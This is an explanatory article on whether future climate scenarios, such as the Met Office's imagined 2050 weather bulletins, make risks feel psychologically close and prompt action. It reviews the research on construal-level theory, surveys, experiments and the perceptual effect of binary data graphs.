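# Future Scenarios, Psychological Distance and Fatalism: Whether Imagined Futures Make Global Risks Feel Personal

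## What does it mean for a distant risk to feel personally relevant?

A future scenario describes how the world might develop. Armies first used scenarios for planning, and governments, companies and climate scientists adopted them later. More recently, weather services, United Nations agencies, film-makers and campaigners have turned them into scenes for the general public, hoping that people who can picture a risk will feel it as their own and act on it. Psychologists study whether this happens using the idea of psychological distance, which is how far an event feels from oneself. They also study whether a grim enough picture of the future might leave people overwhelmed or convinced that nothing they do will matter. Most of the research concerns climate change, with less on nuclear war and artificial intelligence.

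### A weather bulletin from 2050

In June 2022 the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, published a bulletin for the Glastonbury music festival of 2050. The presenter, Aidan McGivern, used the map and colours of an ordinary forecast to show days of 38°C and nights that never got below 23°C. The Met Office's *How we make our 2050 ‘forecasts’, and why we do them* (2022) explains the method. James Pope, of the climate projections team, began with UK projections that assume high greenhouse gas emissions. They include several runs of a climate model, each with slightly different atmospheric conditions and therefore different weather on any given date. Pope searched the runs for notable weather on 22–26 June 2050 and found a serious heatwave in one. The climate model works in the same way as the model behind the daily forecast, so McGivern could load the numbers into the usual graphics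 software.

The temperatures come from a model, but nobody simulated whether Glastonbury would still exist in 2050. The presenter speaking from that year is invented, as is the idea that anyone could know one particular week's weather so far ahead. The 38°C is a real model output, but Pope picked that run because its weather was notable, and viewers can't tell from the bulletin how many of the other runs had a mild, drizzly festival.

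In a data-driven scenario, the main quantities come from measurements or models and the writer invents the rest, in proportions that vary. In 2014 the World Meteorological Organization began asking television presenters around the world to imagine a weather report from 2050. WMO's *Weather reports from the future* (2015) presents the results as possible scenarios that draw on current science. The UN Development Programme later had children present the 2050 weather report instead (UNDP, 2024).

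### Scenarios, forecasts and prophecies

For the fiftieth anniversary of the UK's 1976 heatwave, the Met Office made a new scenario for 2056, with a peak of 45°C in England and nine consecutive days above 40°C somewhere in the country. The Met Office's *UK could see 45°C by 2056, scientists reflect on 1976 heatwave anniversary* (2026) states that this is "not a forecast of a specific future event". Two partner institutions still used the word "forecast" in their headlines: Newcastle University's *The UK is forecast to reach 45°C by 2056* (2026) and the University of Reading's *UK forecast to reach 45°C by 2056* (2026).

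A forecast starts from today's observed weather and tells people what will probably happen at a particular time and place. Anyone can check it afterwards, and the Met Office reports that 92.5% of its next-day temperature forecasts are accurate to within 2°C. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions about what drives change, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A climate scenario might describe the summers that become possible if emissions follow a particular course. A prophecy describes the future without any such condition, while fiction doesn't have to be plausible, so a novelist can invent a 60°C summer in Leeds. People who hear a scenario as a prophecy miss what its makers wanted to show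 them, that the outcome depends on choices.

Definitions of "scenario" vary, though. Richter, Gabe-Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the potential impact of future scenarios by integrating psychological principles*, sort scenarios into predictive ones (what will happen), explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (what should happen). The IPCC's definition excludes the predictive kind.

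One episode shows how easily these categories can be confused. In 2020 the Met Office made a hypothetical weather bulletin for 23 July 2050. In July 2022 the real forecast looked almost identical for large parts of the country, as Egypt Independent (2022) reported, and the village of Coningsby then reached 40.3°C, which the Met Office records as the UK's first temperature above 40°C. The episode showed that such weather was already possible in the climate of 2022, so the 2050 date had, if anything, made the heat look further off than it was. It did not show that the scenario came true 28 years early, because the bulletin was never a prediction for that date.

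### Where the emissions come from

Behind most climate scenarios lies an assumption about how societies will develop. Since the mid-2010s researchers have mostly taken theirs from the shared socioeconomic pathways, or SSPs. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015), in *The roads ahead*, describe the five stories at their core. The team worked backwards. It first decided which outcomes the set should span, namely worlds in which cutting emissions is easy or hard and worlds in which adapting to climate change is easy or hard. Then it asked experts which social conditions would produce each combination. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *What are Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)?* gives the result:

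| Pathway | Story | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Low | High |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low |

Each story comes with numbers for things like population and economic growth but leaves out climate change and climate policy. Researchers put these numbers, along with assumptions about policy, into models of energy and land use to estimate emissions, then use climate models to estimate the resulting temperatures. A label such as SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth story with a radiative forcing (extra heating of the planet) of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The Glastonbury bulletin used RCP8.5, an older pathway with the same forcing level.

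Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, have since judged the emissions in that top pathway implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. They designed seven replacement scenarios, which the modelling teams built on updated SSPs, and assigned no probabilities to them. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the new set leads to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of global warming by 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the old set.

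This mostly doesn't undermine the bulletins because, as the Met Office argues, the pathways differ much less by 2050 than they do late in the century. The 2056 scenario is harder to defend, since it assumes about 2.5°C of global warming. Under the new medium pathway, which assumes current policies continue, Hausfather's central estimate is that warming passes 2°C around 2050 and reaches 2.9°C in 2100. Warming of 2.5°C by 2056 is possible, but it would be much faster than that estimate.

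O'Neill and colleagues wrote the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) mainly for researchers, not to move the public. They deliberately kept each pathway generic so that it could stand for a broad family of futures. Anyone who wants viewers to recognise their own street in SSP3 therefore has to add local details.

### Four kinds of distance

The social psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the standard account of what adding the street might do in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010). An event can be distant in time, in space, socially (it happens to people unlike oneself) or hypothetically (it seems unlikely to happen). All four distances start from the same point, oneself, here, now and for certain. Some studies measure the opposite, psychological closeness, directly.

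For a British viewer, the Glastonbury bulletin removes the distance in space and probably the social distance too, since the festival-goers in the heat are much like those of today, but it leaves the distance in time unchanged. Its effect on how likely the event seems is less clear. The graphics carry a note that this is not an actual forecast, but Richter and colleagues review evidence that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and that detailed descriptions make imagining easier. Logically, though, added detail can't make an event more likely, so a heatwave during Glastonbury can't be more likely than a heatwave in general.

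The theory itself runs as follows.

1. People directly experience only the present moment and place. To think about anything else they have to form a mental picture of it, a "construal".
2. They usually know less detail about distant things, so they picture them through features that hold steady when details change, such as the purpose of an action. This is a high, or abstract, construal level. They picture near things at a low level, with particulars and context.
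3. The habit generalises. People think more abstractly about a distant event even when they have the same information about it as about a near one.
4. The link works in both directions, so thinking about something abstractly makes it feel further away.
5. The four distances affect one another. An event that is remote in space may also seem less likely, or later.

The construal level then changes what people weigh. They give more weight to whether something is desirable when it is distant, and to whether it is feasible when it is close. People think of moving house next year as a fresh start, but the day before the move they think about packing. Similarly, a voter may ask whether a carbon tax planned for 2045 is right, but may think about the price of petrol if the tax starts next month.

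The theory predicts a change in how people think, which need not lead to more action. In the petrol example, closeness makes people more aware of the drawbacks of acting as well as the harm. To predict more action, one must also assume that particulars motivate people more than principles do. Richter and colleagues make this assumption, linking abstraction to a sense that the risk is irrelevant and to less willingness to act. Bertoli, De Cesaris and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition in Climate Change*, likewise link distance in time to abstract thinking and reduced urgency, though they also mention recent evidence that casts doubt on messages about temporal distance. Whether most people feel that climate change is distant in the first place is disputed.

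### Advice for scenario-makers

Richter and colleagues draw on the psychology to recommend scenarios that stir emotion and mental imagery, use stories and pictures, and suit the audience in time frame, place and language. They also want the people concerned to help write the scenarios and work out local solutions.

The advice on stories relies on two processes. The first is narrative transportation, or becoming absorbed in a story with attention, imagery and feeling all engaged. A main character who resembles the audience should make this easier. The second is episodic future thinking, or imagining a specific future event as if living through it. Bertoli and colleagues describe brain-imaging work in which this used much the same brain network as remembering the past.

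Richter and colleagues favour scenarios set ten to fifteen years ahead over those set in 2050 or 2100 because, they say, people typically think about ten years ahead. But over such short periods, regional climate cycles obscure long-term change, so the scenario that feels closest may be the one that shows that change least clearly.

They also insist on pairing emotion with specific actions, because of what psychologists call efficacy. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take an action, response efficacy is the belief that the action works, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed.

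Richter and colleagues make a reasoned proposal but don't test it with an experiment of their own. They acknowledge that little research has evaluated scenarios. For example, studies of scenarios that communities helped to write report better results than studies of ready-made ones, but Richter and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the difference directly. They also warn that immersing people in a threat that already feels close may leave them overwhelmed and helpless.

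### Five things that are easy to confuse

Laura Tobin, one of the presenters of the 2056 bulletin, has a daughter. "As a mum, that doesn't feel like a weather statistic," she said in the University of Reading announcement. Although 2056 was still just as far away, she was expressing personal relevance, the judgement that a risk affects one's own life or people one cares about.

A risk that feels close often feels personally relevant too, but not always. An office worker with good air conditioning may see a heatwave due this weekend as other people's problem. Perceived risk is a separate judgement about how likely and how severe the harm is. Worry is a feeling, and many smokers know the odds without worrying about them. Action is what somebody does. A worried tenant may have no power to insulate the flat, while a landlord with no interest in the climate may insulate the whole building to save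 on heating. A study that finds a shift in closeness therefore needs separate evidence to show a change in relevance, perceived risk, worry or action.

Critics fear that dystopian framing, which presents the future mainly through severe damage or social breakdown, may cause fatalism, overwhelm and disengagement, which also need to be distinguished. Fatalism is the belief that the bad outcome will come whatever anyone does. A viewer of the 2056 bulletin is fatalistic if they conclude that 45°C is coming no matter how fast emissions fall. Overwhelm is distress that exceeds a person's sense of being able to cope, as when a parent lies awake after the bulletin and can't face the subject at breakfast. Disengagement is the withdrawal of attention, support or effort. A donor who cancels a monthly gift to a climate charity has disengaged, whether out of despair or because the rent went up. Fatalism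 and overwhelm don't necessarily lead to disengagement, since the fatalistic viewer may go on cycling to work and the sleepless parent may join a campaign.

### How studies measure a change

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read or watch a scenario and others to a control group that gets something neutral or nothing. A megastudy is a large experiment that compares many messages or exercises with the same control group on the same outcomes.

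The outcomes differ in how much they require of participants. Researchers may ask about belief (how serious a threat climate change is, from 0 to 100), support for a policy such as a carbon tax, or intention, such as a plan to fly less next year. Participants can give a greener answer to any of these without giving up money or effort. A donation measure lets them give away part of a real payment. An effort measure gives them a tedious task, such as checking pages of numbers, and a tree is planted for each page they finish. Even these are small acts, usually done within minutes of the message.

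To compare results across such different scales, researchers divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. The result is called *d*. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 and the scenario group averages 5 points more than the control group, *d* is 0.2.

A more intuitive version is the chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The gap between the two people, measured in SDs, then averages *d*. Because both scores vary, the gap has an SD of √(1² + 1²) = √2. The chance that the gap is above zero is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

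For *d* = 0.2 this comes to Φ(0.14), or about 56%, compared with 50% for a message with no effect. An effect of 0.5 gives about 64%, and 0.8 about 71%. A small shift in everyone and a large shift in a few people can produce much the same *d*, so the 56% should not be read as the share of people the message moved. The conversion is only a rough guide for donations, because many people give nothing and the scores are far from a bell curve.

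## Do people see climate change as distant, and does that hold them back?

People who make fictional weather bulletins from 2050 usually think the public does little about climate change because it sees the problem as happening later, somewhere else and to somebody else. If they're right, showing viewers a heatwave at Glastonbury is a sensible remedy. But if most viewers already believe that climate change is here, the presenter is telling them something they know, and the bulletin won't remove whatever stopped them from acting.

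Whether the belief holds people back is a separate question, since they could see climate change as distant and act anyway.

### Where the diagnosis came from

The stock image of climate change is a polar bear on a shrinking block of ice. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), this image makes climate change seem like a distant problem affecting an animal most people have never encountered.

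Early research seemed to show that people see climate change as distant and that this holds them back. In studies going back to 1998, people tended to see it as a danger to strangers, faraway places and the natural world more than to themselves (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, 2016). Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) surveyed UK residents about all four kinds of distance, which nobody had done systematically for climate change. According to *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019), the main result was that people who felt climate change was closer were more concerned about it and more prepared to use less energy.

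Researchers still cite that survey as evidence that climate change feels distant, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Brügger and colleagues note that roughly 40–50% of the respondents saw climate change as close on the various dimensions. People who thought it would hit developing countries were also more prepared to act. This makes sense, since someone in Britain can turn the heating down for the sake of people in Bangladesh without feeling personally at risk.

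A better-supported finding is that people expect climate change to harm others more than themselves. According to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, this bias has persisted in the United States even though communities across the country have already suffered considerable damage.

News coverage may encourage people to see climate change as distant. Guenther, Meyer and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,010 articles about climate futures from Germany, India, South Africa and the United States and found four ways of framing the subject. Two were distant threats, to humanity and to ecosystems, and the other two were solutions and economic opportunities. The project's coders counted 1,262 scenarios in these articles. These most often concerned the climate or ecosystems, covered the whole globe, and had either no clear date or one more than fifty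 years away. Journalists hardly ever wrote scenarios about people's habits or ways of life, which were the closest to readers. The coverage made climate futures seem close only in likelihood, since journalists mostly presented them as likely or very likely.

The coders assessed the articles, though, not how readers interpreted them. The team also chose articles that seemed to contain a future scenario, so the sample can't show how much climate coverage deals with current or recent events, such as floods.

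### What people tell pollsters

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, went through the opinion polls and came to the opposite view: most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. The British Psychological Society gives a count in its summary of the review. In 12 of the 27 international polls, a consistent majority said that climate change was already occurring. Twelve is fewer than half, which may only mean that many of the polls asked about something else. All of them also predate April 2023, when the review came out.

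The polls are consistent with the finding that people expect others to suffer more. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which people thought the impacts had begun but expected worse ones later. A woman in Leeds can believe that climate change has already reached Yorkshire and that the worst will come after 2080, mostly in Bangladesh.

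Whether a researcher records the woman in Leeds as close or distant depends on the question. *Emotional reactions to climate change*, which compared France, Germany, Norway and the UK, used several. One asked when, if at all, the respondent's country would start to feel the effects, with answers from "we are already feeling the effects" to "never". She would choose the first answer and get the closest possible score. Another asked whether she agreed that other countries would mostly bear the impacts. She would agree, and the researchers would score her as distant. Her two answers are consistent, and neither shows how much harm she expects in her own life.

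### Problems with measuring distance

*A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) found measurement problems throughout the field. It covered 84 studies, of which 33 measured people's sense of distance at one point in time and 51 tried to change it. Some questionnaires asked whether the impacts were mostly close to home or mostly far away, which left people who thought "both" with no good answer. Some defined the distant future as a particular number of years, while others let respondents decide what "distant" meant.

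More than half of the 25 studies that used standard questionnaires also combined several kinds of distance into one score. This makes sense if the four distances rise and fall together, as Trope and Liberman's theory predicts, but they don't always. Children who wrote questions about climate change for a panel of experts described it as happening in distant places now and reaching their own area later. A single score would average these answers into a moderate distance and hide the difference between them.

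Adults in the interview studies were often sure that climate change was real but unsure when, where and how it would affect them. Some described it as both near and distant in the same conversation. In one study, residents of a flood-prone area sometimes deliberately distanced themselves from the consequences because they found them overwhelming. This was a way of coping with a risk they already understood, so a campaign to make climate change feel closer might not help them.

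Researchers also disagree about whether psychological distance is a lasting belief, like a political opinion, or a passing state that a page of text can alter. Those who run surveys tend to treat it as a belief, while those who run experiments treat it as a state. Keller and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which it is. They advise researchers to ask how distant something specific seems, such as a particular impact or policy, instead of climate change as a whole.

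### Do people who feel distant do less?

Reviewers disagree about whether people who see climate change as distant are less willing to act. Lab Manager reports that van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 26 studies and only nine found this link. In some of the others, people who thought that climate change would affect distant places and communities wanted to do more. Maiella and colleagues reviewed 19 articles and concluded that people are generally more inclined to act when climate change seems close, with exceptions in both directions. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, which looks only at social and spatial distance, describes the survey evidence as consistently showing that people are less willing to act when the harm is further away. The reviewers selected different studies, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

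A link between distance and inaction in a survey wouldn't show that distance causes inaction. People who already care about the climate may be quicker to connect a dry summer with global warming, so their concern makes it feel closer. Five of the ten questions about distance that Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon asked were also about hypothetical distance, meaning how uncertain climate change seems. A scale like this partly measures whether people believe in the problem, and those who doubt it are unlikely to want to pay for a solution.

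In surveys of 217 and 216 Australians, Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish between seeing climate change as distant and thinking abstractly. They measured abstract thinking in two ways. In one, people chose between a concrete and an abstract description of an activity, such as "planting seeds" or "getting fresh vegetables" for growing a garden. In the other, people were told that the average shower uses 62 litres of water and estimated the most and the least that anyone uses, on the theory that abstract thinkers give wider ranges.

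People who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices in the first survey, but not in the second. Abstract thinking predicted support for climate policies in the first survey and, less clearly, personal behaviour in the second. It was unrelated to how distant climate change felt in either survey, although construal-level theory predicts that the two go together.

### Can a page of text bring climate change closer?

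Experiments can separate cause from effect, usually by comparing the effects of reading about climate change where people live with those of reading about it elsewhere.

Brügger and colleagues knew of four such experiments on climate change before their own, and none clearly favoured the local version. In one, Spence and Pidgeon (2010) showed British participants a flood map and photographs of recognisable flooded places in the UK, while a comparison group saw similar material about continental Europe. The two groups' attitudes to cutting emissions were the same. The most encouraging result came from Scannell and Gifford (2013), whose posters about local impacts made people more engaged than no poster at all, while a poster about a distant impact did not. But they never compared the local and distant posters directly, and some of the local ones showed forest fires or beetle infestations while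 the distant one showed rising seas, so people may have been responding more to the fires than to how close the impacts were.

Brügger and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 80 psychology students at a British university read a text about the causes and consequences of climate change. One version mentioned the UK three times, and the other referred to the whole world in the same places. On a five-point scale, average support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 in the UK group and 3.54 in the global group. Intentions to act personally averaged 3.43 in both groups.

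Three mentions of the UK are unlikely to have much effect, so for the second experiment the researchers wrote a text with more than twenty references to places and recruited 330 UK residents with an average age of 32. This still barely changed how distant climate change felt. Readers of the British version averaged 3.33 on the distance scale and readers of the global version 3.59, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. The British version raised people's estimates of the risk to themselves and their area, which averaged 3.49, compared with 3.31 for the global version. That difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or a 57% chance that a randomly chosen reader of the local text sees more personal risk than a reader of the global one. Support for policies (3.37 against 3.36) and personal intentions (3.40 against 3.45) were about the same for both versions.

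The text made people see more risk to themselves, which is an effect scenario-makers care about, but it didn't make them feel much closer to climate change or any more willing to act.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Keller and colleagues list Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) among the successes because reducing distance made participants more willing to act. They also list one experiment in which it backfired and another in which it had no effect. In an experiment with 319 participants, Wang and colleagues varied distance in time and how abstractly people thought, then gave them a chance to donate. Neither change increased donations. If anything, participants who saw climate change as further off did more for the environment.

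In *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) tried to make climate change feel closer socially and in time, but this had inconsistent effects on how distant it seemed to people. An online experiment in Germany, *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, found that people were more willing to act when the consequences were closer, though the actions were low-cost ones.

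van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed 30 experiments altogether. In 25 of them, according to Lab Manager, the researchers failed to show that reducing distance increased climate action. Tallies like this are crude, because a small experiment can easily miss a small effect, and "failed to show" doesn't mean that the true effect is zero. Still, if closeness had a large and dependable effect on action, more than five of the thirty should have found it.

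Some kinds of psychological distance may also matter more than others. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* tested them separately with 700 US Republicans, using descriptions of natural disasters. When the disaster struck people in the respondents' own social group, respondents' attitudes to climate policy and related questions were 2–5 percentage points more favourable to climate action. It generally made no clear difference whether the disaster was nearby, soon or likely. For this audience at least, who is harmed in a future scenario seems to matter more than whether it is set in 2030 or 2050.

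### Fear and scepticism

Brügger and colleagues weren't surprised that closeness failed to increase support, since construal-level theory predicts only that distance changes which considerations people rely on. They treated fear as a concrete reaction to the immediate situation and scepticism about climate change as a set of abstract beliefs. They therefore expected people thinking about nearby impacts to rely on their fear, and people thinking about distant ones to rely on their scepticism.

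In the first experiment, students' judgements of risk mostly matched the predictions. Among those who had read about the UK, the more frightened students saw more risk, while scepticism made no reliable difference. Among those who had read about the world, more sceptical students saw much less risk (0.58 SD less for each extra SD of scepticism), and fear made hardly any difference.

Support for policies to adapt to climate change, such as protection against floods and heat, followed a similar pattern. Sceptics supported these policies less than others did after reading the global text, but not reliably less after reading the British one. If this holds up, a council that wants to build flood defences might win over some doubters by talking about the local river, even if average support doesn't change. Sceptical students were still less willing than others to take personal action, whichever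 text they had read.

The result calls for caution because the sample was small and the two groups answered different questions about risk. Students who had read about the UK judged the chance of water shortages, for example, where they lived, while the others judged the chance of shortages in much of the world. A sceptic may doubt the two risks for different reasons.

The second experiment used the same risk questions for everyone and tested whether fear was the cause. Along with the text, participants watched one of two three-minute videos. The frightening one had dramatic music, thunder, cow carcasses on dry land and a car swept away by a flood. The calmer one covered the same consequences with neutral music, sheep on bare ground and a parked car in water up to its lights. The frightening video made people more afraid, but it didn't make those who had read about the UK see more risk or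 become more willing to act.

When the researchers grouped people by how much fear they reported, regardless of the videos, the earlier pattern returned for perceived risk and also appeared for personal intentions, but not for policy support. This suggests that something other than the videos lay behind the fear. People who already saw a serious risk may have been more afraid as a result, or people strongly attached to their area may have been both more afraid and more willing to protect it. Either way, scenario-makers can't assume that adding thunder to a local story will have the same effect as fear that people already feel.

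### A large test of the theory

The explanation for Brügger's results assumed that nearness makes people think concretely, but the team's own evidence for this was mixed. In the first experiment, students who had read about the UK sorted climate impacts into about as many categories as the other students did, although concrete thinkers should have used more. In a pilot study for the second experiment, readers of the UK text were better at spotting missing details in pictures, as the theory predicts, but they didn't rate climate change as any closer.

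Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, have since tested the assumption on a much larger scale. Researchers in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions ran four experiments with 11,775 participants. None of the experiments concerned climate change. Participants imagined everyday activities and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For example, locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". If the theory is right, people should choose the abstract description more often when the activity is further away.

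| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Doing them in a new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person doing them | No matching study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | No matching study | 0.03 |

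The effect of time remained, but at about a tenth of its original size. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. The effects of space and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero.

The result for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions also sound more flattering ("securing the house" makes a person seem more purposeful than "putting a key in the lock"), and participants chose flattering descriptions for people like themselves. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

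The manipulations hardly changed how abstractly people thought, even though they did change how distant things seemed. Other participants rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (*d* = 0.98), and the differences for the remaining distances were even larger.

The original study of time had 32 participants and the original study of space had 68. Studies that small reach statistical significance only when their estimates are large, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large. Calderon and colleagues calculated that detecting the effect of time they found would normally take almost 5,000 people, whereas the median study in the earlier literature had 70.

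Supporters of the theory have some replies to the failed replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on it, cites considerable evidence for the effect, including large recent studies with plans registered in advance. Calderon and colleagues concede that their questionnaire captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction and that an improved version may give larger effects. About 17% of their participants also failed a question about what they had just imagined, though excluding them hardly changed the estimates. The team tested whether distance changes how people think, but not whether it changes what they do, which could happen by some other route.

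For scenario-makers, the most important of these points is that distance is only weakly linked to abstract thinking. Richter and colleagues' advice to choose near dates and familiar places relies partly on that link, so it needs other support. It may still have some, because people can care about their own town, or find it easier to picture, however abstractly they are thinking.

### What remains of the diagnosis

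Most people no longer think climate change belongs to the far future and to faraway places, if they ever did. But many who accept that it has begun still expect it to hurt others more than themselves. A scenario could narrow that gap, as Brügger's second text did when it raised people's sense of personal risk. The evidence that this gap is what stops people from acting is much weaker, since most of the experiments that tried to close it produced no detectable increase in action.

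Repeating the claim that the public sees climate change as distant may even do harm. People tend to underestimate how much their neighbours support climate policies, and van Valkengoed suggested to Grist that this myth could be one reason. People who believe that nobody else is worried have less reason to attend a meeting, and politicians who believe it have less reason to take political risks on climate policy.

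## Do projections, charts and maps make a future risk feel personal?

Data might persuade people that climate change will harm them as well as others, by showing that the danger is greater than they thought or that it reaches a place they know. Temperature projections mostly show how great the danger is, while a flood map that includes the reader's house shows that it reaches them. Researchers have tested both, and neither has worked as reliably as its makers hoped.

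### Six futures for Spain

In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) tested whether worse news about the future persuades people more. In April 2024, they showed each of 3,019 people in Spain one of six futures, chosen at random. A graph showed the planet's measured temperature up to 2020 in red and its projected temperature to 2100 in green. A short text, beginning "According to some experts", described what the warming could do.

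| Warming by 2100 (approximate) | Increase in extreme weather | Effects on the economy and health |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 15% | Some |
| 2.0°C | 25% | Unspecified |
| 2.5°C | 50% | Significant |
| 3.0°C | 100% | Very significant |
| 3.5°C | 150% | Very significant and irreversible |
| 4.0°C | 200% | Irreversible and catastrophic |

Participants then considered two of three policies: building renewable power plants, subsidising electric cars and renovating buildings to save energy. They rated from 0 to 10 whether the state should pay for each one, and how willing they were to pay higher taxes for it.

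People who had read about catastrophe gave much the same answers as people who had read about 1.5°C. Willingness to pay was slightly higher at the two ends of the range than in the middle, but chance could easily explain that. Left-wing participants supported the policies more than right-wing participants, whichever future they read about, and neither side reacted more strongly to the worse futures.

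Everyone in this experiment saw a scenario, so the results can show whether a severe scenario works better than a mild one, but not whether a scenario works better than none. About 330 people rated each policy after each scenario. With groups of that size, researchers will usually detect a difference of 0.2 SD between two scenarios but could easily miss a smaller one.

In May and June 2025 the team surveyed another 3,997 people. This time the warming was always 2.5°C and the type of disaster varied. Five groups read about torrential rain, floods, wildfires, heatwaves or droughts, and a control group read about no disaster. Reading about rain, floods or heatwaves made no significant difference to support for state-funded renewable plants or to willingness to pay taxes for them. Wildfires and droughts had detectable effects, but these were inconsistent and went in opposite directions. With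 five disasters and two questions, there were ten comparisons, so a stray result could easily arise by chance.

Rodon and colleagues suggest that their wording was too abstract and that 2100 was too far away to feel urgent. They also caution that the results apply to these policies and to Spain, where political parties argue less about climate change than in some other countries.

The point about abstract wording fits the first survey better than the second. In 2025, the torrential rain text mentioned the recent flooding in Valencia and Albacete, the wildfire text mentioned Galicia and inland Castellón, and the heatwave text described several days above 40°C, which southern Spain had already recorded. It is hard to write a more concrete message for a national audience, though someone in Madrid may still feel that Valencia is far away.

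Participants may also have learned nothing new from the scenarios. Only 2% of the Spanish participants denied that climate change was happening, and support for renewable plants was already so high that it had little room to rise. Answers about taxes hardly moved either, even though many were near the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to change. A person can be sure that 4°C of warming would be a catastrophe and still think that the government would waste the tax money. The team did not ask whether the scenarios felt close or personally relevant, so some may have felt that way without changing anyone's view of taxes.

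A shorter horizon may help, but the evidence is thin. In *Co-created Future Scenarios as a Tool to Communicate Sustainable Development*, Richter, Sumeldan and colleagues (2021) gave 109 high school students on the Philippine island of Palawan stories about a local family fifteen years in the future. After a creative exercise based on the stories, the students were keener to help make their community sustainable and felt more able to do so. However, every student received a scenario, and they answered the same questions before and after it on the same day, so part of the change may have come from spending a day on the subject with enthusiastic researchers. The stories also differed from the Spanish texts in much more than the date, since local people had helped write them.

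### The lake that stopped freezing

A graph of rising temperatures does a poor job of showing how warming affects daily life, because temperatures vary so much from year to year. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, compared this kind of graph with one of binary data, which has only two possible values. They told 766 Americans about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters where people skate on the lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter, with one row of dots for "froze" and another for "did not freeze". The researchers paired each temperature graph with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend over time.

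People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on Townsville at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The difference is 0.4 SD, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph has a 61% chance of giving a higher rating than one who saw the temperatures. Those who saw the lake graph also thought the town had warmed more, even though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment, when they drew a trend line through the temperatures, and when they used records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7). In a version with a control group that saw no climate data, both graphs raised the ratings, and the lake graph raised them more.

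Liu and colleagues think that binary data create the illusion of a sudden change. In a further experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake graph thought the pattern clearly broke at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The lake-graph group also agreed more about the year of the break. Yet the researchers had generated both kinds of data with a steady rate of change.

To explain the illusion, they generated 30 new pairs of temperature and lake data, again with gradual trends, and worked out what an ideal observer would conclude from them. For each year *i*, this observer uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that the pattern changed there:

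P(change at *i* | data) ∝ P(data | change at *i*) × P(change at *i*)

The observer starts by assuming that a change is equally likely in every year, so the answer depends on how well the data fit a change in that year.

1. For temperatures, a break means one average before year *i* and a different average after it, with the same spread around both. Winters vary a lot anyway, so a slow drift looks much like ordinary variation and no year stands out.
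2. For the lake, a break means one fixed chance of freezing before year *i* and a different chance after it. Yes-or-no data have no separate spread that could absorb the drift. Decades in which the lake nearly always froze, followed by decades in which it seldom did, therefore look like a sudden drop in the chance of freezing.

The team checked this by giving the model a much smaller temperature spread than the real one. The model then detected sharper breaks in the temperature graphs too.

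The illusion is probably only part of the explanation. People who noticed a break rated the impact of climate change higher (7.6 against 6.7), but people who already take climate change seriously may be more likely to see one. The lake graph is also easier to read, and losing a skating season is sadder than having a winter one degree warmer. When the researchers gave the same dots duller labels, winters above or below 29°F, the effect shrank where the trend was unclear but changed little where it was obvious.

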